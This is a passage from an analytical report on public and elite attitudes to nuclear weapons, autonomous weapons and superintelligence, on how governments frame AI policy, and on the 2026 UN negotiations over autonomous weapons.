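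The refusal to strike NATO was almost the same as in the pair's 2021 survey, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Smetana and Onderco (2023), in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, had also found that Russians were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to the same use of conventional weapons. They call the Russian public's belief in the taboo "rather firm", but Levada's ordinary polls suggest that it is less stable. Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share who thought nuclear use in Ukraine would be justified peaked at 39 percent in November 2024, five months after the experiment, and had fallen to 29 percent by June 2026. People living under a repressive government may also hide their opinions, but pundits on Russian television had been promoting nuclear strikes, so fear gave respondents little reason to say they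 opposed them.

### Do leaders hold the taboo even if the public does not?

Tannenwald replies that these experiments measure the wrong people. She argues that the taboo binds leaders and institutions, so it need not show up in the private opinions of citizens who have never thought about the matter. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* makes the related point that prominent people would speak out in a real crisis, whereas a survey respondent reads a short article and answers alone.

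The evidence on elites partly supports this reply. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf) found substantial gaps between British parliamentarians and the public. *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes a European study in which most people in both groups opposed nuclear use, and elites were more reluctant than the public. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) attributes such gaps to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and seldom thinking about them. But greater reluctance among elites does not prove a taboo. They may know more about the dangers, so their reluctance could also come from weighing the consequences.

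Public opinion can also influence leaders. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. They became significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons after learning that the public supported one, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). This is a problem for Tannenwald, because if public opinion can move officials towards a first strike, weak public aversion matters even if officials start out with a stronger one.

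American veterans and serving military personnel are divided over whether they would obey an order to take part in a nuclear attack on a city. Carpenter's laboratory surveyed 750 of them in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that 44 percent would obey and 42 percent would refuse. Only 21 percent said that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons. Carpenter thinks the taboo may be getting stronger, because support for the president's sole authority to launch fell by ten points during the crisis. But that question probably measures trust in the president at least as much as attitudes to nuclear weapons.

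### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The laws of war refer to the "public conscience", so campaigners for a ban often cite polls in which most people oppose such weapons.

Michael Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Earlier polls had asked about the weapons without any context, and Horowitz varied the context in two experiments on Americans. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. By the test that Press, Sagan and Valentino used, these shifts mean that the opposition rests on a calculation of consequences.

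Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter investigated where aversion to autonomous weapons comes from. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), they found that Americans who had watched a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to these weapons. Reminding keen science fiction viewers of popular culture before the survey strengthened this link. However, people choose their own films, so an existing dislike of armed robots may have influenced what they watched.

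In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment on a large sample of Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka separated several objections to autonomous weapons, including that they will make mistakes, that nobody will be responsible for those mistakes, and that being killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity. Opinions depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. The evidence that dignity mattered was limited. Dignity is the objection most like a taboo because greater accuracy does not address it, whereas the objection to errors should fade as the technology improves.

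Aversion to autonomous weapons weakens considerably when they work better or when an enemy has them. Aversion to nuclear weapons also falls as their advantage grows, though some remains after seventy years of non-use.

### Polls on superintelligence

Most evidence on public attitudes to superintelligence comes from ordinary polls in the United States, often sponsored by groups with a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, campaigns for a prohibition and has encouraged independent researchers to run more such surveys. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* gives the results of the institute's forced-choice questions.

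News organizations and universities have polled on AI more broadly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about threats to human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers a poll on a bill in Congress, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers one on whether companies should build superintelligence.

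| Source and date | Respondents | What they were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | US adults | Superhuman AI should wait until proven safe and controllable, or never come | 64% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely US voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely US voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
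| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely US voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | US voters | A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
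| Mousicos, October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative: 21 percent chose a ban over mandatory standards, and 63 percent chose one over no regulation. If everyone who preferred a ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, 42 of those 63 points came from people who would rather have had standards. These results would let a campaigner truthfully report majority support for a ban and an AI company truthfully report that only a fifth of voters want one. Part of the gap may also come from the word "temporary", which appeared in only one of the two choices.

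Support for the bill in Congress probably reached 68 percent partly because the yes-or-no question offered no milder alternative. Many people choose a middle course when one is offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute from August 2023 in which 72 percent preferred slowing development, and an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66 percent agreed that it needs to slow down. The wordings differ too much to show a trend, but people were evidently wary in 2023, well before AI could do most of what it does now.

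Public opinion in Britain looks similar. In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

Most of this opposition looks conditional. A person who wants superintelligence to wait until scientists have proved it safe would presumably accept it afterwards, as would many of those who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Absolute refusal is less common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. These people are the most likely to hold something like a taboo, but a poll that describes superintelligence in only one way can't show whether they would still refuse if the benefits were large. Researchers could test this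 by telling one group that superintelligence would probably cure most cancers and another that it would bring only slightly faster growth, and by varying the risk of losing control in the same way. If people hold a taboo, the share who refuse should barely change.

The same kind of experiment could test the effect of a foreign rival. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Horowitz's respondents faced something like that choice, and many changed their minds. If people think about superintelligence as they think about autonomous weapons, news of a Chinese project would weaken support for a ban.

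### From opinion to policy

Even a perfect survey of the public would be a poor guide to what a government will do. Officials decide with secret intelligence, under pressure from allies and rivals, and sometimes in a hurry. They might also have to give up a lead over China and a great deal of tax revenue to impose a ban that a survey respondent can choose without giving up anything. Logan attributes the gap between elites and the public to the fact that most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. This explanation probably applies even more to a technology that nobody has built. Such opinions can change quickly once political parties and companies start to argue about the issue.

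Polls of Americans and Britons also cannot show how officials see the matter in China, one of the few other countries that might build superintelligence.

American policy on AI is already far from public opinion. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, although 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 67 percent disapprove of his handling of it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at dealing with AI. Many voters who want a slowdown therefore have no obvious party to vote for.

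## Text analysis: AI as ethics issue, innovation race and existential threat

Governments may discount public worry about AI partly because they see AI as a different kind of issue than the public does. Researchers study such differences by collecting speeches, strategies and newspaper articles and recording how the writers frame AI.

*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) turns the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of a frame into instructions for a language model, which decides whether each sentence of a parliamentary speech on AI contains a frame. Besides a problem, a culprit and a remedy, a frame usually implies who should be in charge. This matters for AI because a defence ministry and a human rights agency would write very different rules.

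Three frames recur in official talk about AI. The table simplifies them, and few real texts stick to one.

| | Ethics issue | Innovation race | Existential threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Bias, lost privacy, unfair decisions | A rival gets ahead | People lose control of AI and may die out |
| Culprit | Careless developers and powerful companies | Foreign competitors, and regulators at home | Developers who build faster than anyone can make safe |
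| Remedy | Principles, rights, audits and laws | Money, chips, talent and fewer rules | Safety tests, limits or a ban |
| Body in charge | Regulators, courts, UNESCO | National governments and their companies | Safety institutes or a new international agency |

Suppose a company announces a much more capable model. People who use the ethics frame will ask who it might treat unfairly, those who use the race frame will ask which country it comes from, and those who fear extinction will ask whether anyone could shut it down. All three questions are reasonable, but a meeting called to answer one will rarely get to the others.

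### How common each frame is

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) is one of the largest counts of AI frames in news coverage. The study, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched 7.9 million articles from American news sources for 2012 to 2020. It looked for four frames: AI as a competition, as killer robots, as the end of work and as an economic gold rush. It counted the competition frame when a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within twenty characters of a mention of AI.

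Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, only 3,207 used any of the four frames. Competition came up 1,702 times, the end of work 688, the gold rush 670 and killer robots 480. The killer robots frame was almost as common as competition in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, but by 2020 it was the least common of the four.

These counts are less reliable than they look. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the program had missed a frame. This error rate is low, but if it holds for all the articles without a recorded frame, the program missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. Three press-release services supplied 30 percent of the competition articles, so some of the "race" coverage was probably companies advertising that they were ahead of their competitors. The search terms for killer robots also included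 "existential risk", so the results do not distinguish fear of extinction from fear of weapons.

For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) closely read fourteen strategy documents and speeches from China, the United States, France and Germany, and grouped the themes they found. The four governments wanted AI for very different kinds of society, but they told much the same story: AI is coming whatever anyone does, other countries are competing for it, and the nation therefore needs bold leadership. Germany warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that leaders are inconsistent when they describe AI as unstoppable and then ask for support to steer it. The claim that AI is inevitable is an obstacle to any norm against building superintelligence, because people rarely forbid what they think will happen anyway.

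The ethics frame is easier to find in documents that governments write together. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines thirteen texts from international bodies. It codes six of them by hand and identifies 75 concepts, 18 of which appear in all six. Human or fundamental rights were among the main themes in the texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the EU's expert group, whereas a G20 statement on trade and the digital economy focused more on innovation and development. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI came up only twice at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in 2017 but in about 39 speeches in 2023, many of them about "human-centred" AI and ethical principles.

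In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents that governments, international organisations, consultancies, think tanks and campaign groups in Europe and the United States published between 2016 and 2018. Six researchers coded the passages about governance. They found a frame in which the problem is that a few large companies control AI, and the remedy is a more active state and more public participation. They left out ethics guidelines, which other scholars had already studied, so their results do not show how common the ethics frame was. They mention the main criticism of the ethics frame, that vague principles may suit companies that would rather avoid binding law. In a separate piece, Ulnicane notes that policy documents tend to put economic growth and social goals side by side without discussing what to do when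 they conflict.

Researchers have since used AI to read larger collections. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, used ChatGPT to help find themes in 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and reviewed the themes by hand. They describe a period of technological optimism up to 2018, then growing attention to trust and ethics, and from 2022 an attempt to balance innovation with governance. Turobov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) covers 1,041 documents, including some from the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. It reports that these organizations had similar aims, for example on accountability and data protection, rather than splitting into camps as one would expect from the usual story of American and Chinese rivalry.

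This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because international organisations mostly publish what all their members can accept. Politicians may speak differently at home. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. It argues that they are a valuable record of an issue whose political boundaries are still forming. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies a theme of "AI nationalism" in the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Senators and company witnesses wanted to regulate in an American way, and one chief executive warned against copying China's rules.

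A researcher who collects UN documents will probably conclude that the world agrees about AI ethics, while one who reads Senate hearings will probably find a contest between nations.

### Is there really a race?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. It could make countries feel insecure and less willing to talk to one another, and tempt developers to skimp on safety. The following year Heather Roff argued that "arms race" is the wrong term, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and feared that the term might itself make conflict more likely.

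Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a Chinese-American race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation, and the actual race is mostly between American companies.

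China's national AI plan of 2017 called AI "a new focus of international competition", so Americans did not invent the rivalry between the two countries. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) reconstructs the narratives in American, Chinese and EU government documents, and its results support the expectation of an intensifying race between the United States and China. It suggests that a desire for status may be one cause. The EU seems to be more of a bystander, though it hopes to write the rules.

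This evidence does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is narrower than it first appears. A government can want a strong AI industry without wanting to be the first to build superintelligence. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, take a middle position, rejecting "arms race" as a distortion and proposing "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Their research group, PEASEC, adds that opportunities to cooperate exist but governments rarely use them. This seems about right, though "innovation race" still implies that a government has to win.

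Realists would say that governments talk about a race because they are in one. Constructivists think the talk also helps to start one, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea becomes widely accepted. The CSET figures slightly support the constructivists, since the share of AI articles about competition peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan, although many of those articles may have been about companies.

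### From "safety" to "impact"

The names of the international AI summits are a convenient record of official language. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the declaration made at Seoul in May 2024 called for "safety, innovation and inclusivity". France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists its main text as a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with "people, planet and progress" as its themes.

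The British and American governments also renamed the institutes they had set up to test frontier models. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not decide questions of bias or free speech. In June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) interprets the Paris summit as a shift in the global consensus from safety to action and opportunity. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, did tell the summit that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety, but "consensus" is too strong a word. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and its language about inclusion and sustainability fits the ethics frame better than the race frame. China signed at Bletchley, stayed out of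 the Seoul declaration and signed again in Paris, which is not a steady move in any direction.

The changing names also have simpler explanations. Hosts choose titles that suit them. Britain wanted to be known for AI safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. In the United States, the language changed soon after a new president took office, so the election explains that change better than a gradual shift in norms does.

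After being renamed, both institutes continued much of their earlier work, testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is much of what officials at Bletchley had meant by safety. The new names may still matter in the long run, because staff at a "security" institute will find it easier to justify work on weapons than on discrimination.

### The return of "control" and "pacing"

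In 2026 the language of danger returned, often through the words "control" and "pacing". Sam Altman, for example, asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025), but sixteen months later he urged restraint at the Security Council. By then a bill to pause AI was also before Congress.

The argument over whether to slow AI down or speed it up predates 2026. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies it as a central moral debate in material that ends in 2024. The study combines computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. In 2026, the people arguing for restraint seem to have become more prominent.

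"Pacing" keeps the image of a race and changes only how it is run. An official can support it without seeming to give up the American lead, which a "pause" might require. But almost any speed can count as a pace, so governments could agree to pacing and carry on as before. "Control" is also ambiguous. It can mean people's control over machines, a state's control over its companies, or export controls on chips, and a program that counts the word would add these together.

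It is too early to say that governments have changed how they frame AI. The evidence is limited to several prominent statements, and President Trump rejected global governance of AI at the same UN session in September.

### Danger as a reason to win

People often combine the race frame and the existential frame, although the two seem opposed. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, and a careless owner could destroy everyone, it seems to follow that a careful country must build it first. Both frames depend on the belief that AI will be enormously powerful, so every sign of its power can strengthen both.

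Politicians and executives have made versions of this argument for years. *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025) quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world and Elon Musk's warning that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Both prospects give nervous governments a reason to hurry. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards, but also insisted that America, not China, must lead. The Trump administration kept the emphasis on American leadership. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the AI Race*, contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*.

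The combined argument holds only if the leading country gives up some of its lead to work on safety, and a government that believes its rival is close behind will be reluctant to do so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the arms-race frame has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. The combined argument also relies on identity, because it persuades only people who already think of their own country as the careful one. Officials in Beijing could use the same argument to justify a Chinese lead.

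### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many people who use the ethics frame object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, as a *Nature* editorial did in June 2023. In reply, *Big bang, low bar* argues that a sufficiently terrible risk deserves attention even if it is unlikely. De Roucy-Rochegonde sides with the critics, saying that the big technology companies obscure nearer problems, such as intellectual property and taxation, by pointing to remote threats. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers against being distracted by exaggerated fears. It adds a criticism from the global South that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while ignoring present suffering.

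*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. Such talk would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, and this would have to reduce attention to present harms. Either step could fail. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear might not have caused the investment.

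Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

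In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale. Contrary to the distraction argument, they also raised the ratings for immediate harms, by 0.18. The second experiment came closest to supporting the argument. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

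This experiment is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiment counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

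The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes is a small piece of evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out ethics. Britain dropped the word "safety" when it ruled out work on bias, and the American government dropped it while cutting back its efforts against algorithmic discrimination. If the claim were true, ethics should have received more attention as talk of extinction declined. Instead, both received less, apparently because governments turned to the innovation race and national security. Critics who make this claim may still have been right about 2023, when frontier risks took up most of the agenda at the Bletchley summit.

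### What word counts cannot show

Even a perfect count would cover only public statements. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, which says that they calculated every move to keep China from winning, whatever they said in public. Their actions fit this account. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and about two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Someone who read only the summit texts would think the race began in 2025.

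Official documents can also mislead in the other direction. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African governments' speeches and strategies, warns that these texts often contain ambitions that governments cannot carry out in the near term. Close reading avoids some of the problems of counting but has its own. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares people who fear extinction, people who want to speed up AI and scholars critical of both, using one text for each group. This method can explain how an argument works, but not how many officials accept it.

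To show that a frame influenced a decision, a researcher would need private records like those Tannenwald used in her research on nuclear weapons, and governments have released few such records on AI. The next best evidence would be a case in which a government changed its frame and then its policy while everything else stayed the same. The United States changed both in 2025, but it also had a new president, and AI models had become much more capable.

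## Case study: the attempt to ban autonomous weapons

Campaigners have spent fourteen years trying to get governments to treat autonomous weapons as unacceptable, longer than anyone has campaigned against any other use of AI. Human Rights Watch and a few other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. They wanted a treaty before armies came to rely on the weapons. Some of them had worked on the campaign to ban landmines, including Jody Williams, who had shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work. They copied many of its methods. By November 2026 about a hundred governments supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but no such rules existed.

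### What the campaigners object to

The campaign has framed autonomous weapons as a danger to civilians, a gap in accountability and an insult to human dignity.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine might mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle, or fail to notice that a wounded soldier is surrendering. This objection fits the existing laws of war, but it depends on machines being worse at such judgements than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that they could become better, since a robot feels no fear or anger. The American government similarly argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

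The accountability objection to autonomous weapons is that after a wrongful killing, the commander can blame the software and the programmer can blame the commander. Governments have mostly responded by agreeing with the objection. In September 2026 a group of government experts, working by consensus, accepted that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but accepting this principle commits an army to very little.

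In 2019 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer advised campaigners to put the dignity objection first, because better technology cannot resolve it. But a gunner who fires at a map reference twenty kilometres away does not consider the victim as a person any more than an autonomous weapon does. In a survey experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also found limited evidence that dignity matters to Americans.

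### From Geneva to New York

The campaign reached the United Nations quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, urged governments to suspend work on the weapons. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty states had used to ban blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

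Other people and institutions with authority also called for limits on autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter supporting a ban in 2015, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules in 2021. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty.

The CCW's advantage is that the main military powers belong to it, but its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal by objecting. In 2021 they failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Two years later Austria took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, though resolutions are not binding. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly votes later, usually with slightly different totals.

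| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the experts' text with a view to negotiating | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
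| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move on to negotiating | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In 2023 governments voted for little more than a report, and in 2026 nearly as many voted to start negotiating. That is progress even though the number in favour hardly changed, but a yes vote still did not oblige any government to give up a weapon.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Its military interests can't have changed much between 2024 and 2025, but the resolution had become more demanding and the country had a new president. It is unclear from the votes which of these changes mattered more.

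### The Review Conference of November 2026

Since 2023 the CCW's experts had been under instructions to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). They adopted the elements on 4 September 2026. Under these, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the types of target and the area and length of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The ICRC complained that the elements mostly restated general principles of existing law. They include neither of the bans it had wanted, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

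Support for going further had meanwhile grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later more than 70 were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

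The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals to consider. The most ambitious came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
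| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American government argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed the compromise proposal, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The proposal became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding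 and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three.

The mandate that the conference adopted on 21 November requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", still without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how to put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether those laws need codifying or developing. They must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028.

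The conference's final report does not name the states that objected, and the last meetings took place behind closed doors. Løvold is not a neutral source, since he writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. But according to other reports, Russia also blocked negotiations, and its objection is consistent with its votes in New York. The American role is less clear. The United States openly opposed a binding text, but because Russia maintained its objection to the end, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have used its own veto.

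The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was also positive but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The mandate makes some progress, since the experts will now write the instrument itself and not only a list of elements. But their recommendation on its legal form also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol again in 2028, and the mandate gives them no new reason to allow one.

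### Why the landmine campaign was hard to copy

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer predicted trouble for the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. They compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that it followed them too closely.

Autonomy is a function, whereas a landmine is a physical object that campaigners can hold up at a press conference and governments can count and destroy. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of drone with a software update, and a soldier may be able to turn it on and off. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), accordingly describes an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target. An inspector looking at a drone in its crate could learn little about whether its owner was obeying a ban.

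So campaigners had to say how much human involvement is enough, which is harder to fit into a slogan than a demand to ban landmines. In 2013 the British group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control", a phrase that spread widely, partly because it can mean so many things. In March 2026 the diplomats' draft used the wording "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. In September the experts endorsed responsible human command, which nearly every army would say it already has.

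The campaign also had few victims to show. Landmine campaigners brought amputees to conferences and had casualty figures from doctors in dozens of countries. Autonomous and piloted drones cause the same injuries, and usually only the attacker has the records to show which kind was used. In 2017 activists resorted to fiction with *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a link to an operator, but it did not say that they had killed anyone.

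A shortage of victims cannot fully explain why autonomous weapons have not been banned, because blinding lasers were banned when they had hardly any victims either. Armies gave up little when they renounced those lasers, whereas autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon that moves.

Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign argue from ethics, call for a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a class of weapons, and reconsider its choice of forum. The campaign has moved some way in this direction. It now wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and it has put much more effort into the General Assembly.

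### Norms made by engineers and soldiers

Armies were making decisions about human control while diplomats were still arguing over it. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that norms can arise from practice as well as from public debate. People who design, test and use a weapon decide many small questions, such as how many seconds an operator has to object and what the screen shows while the operator can still object. If several armies make similar choices, the result comes to seem normal, even though nobody proposed it as a norm and no parliament discussed it.

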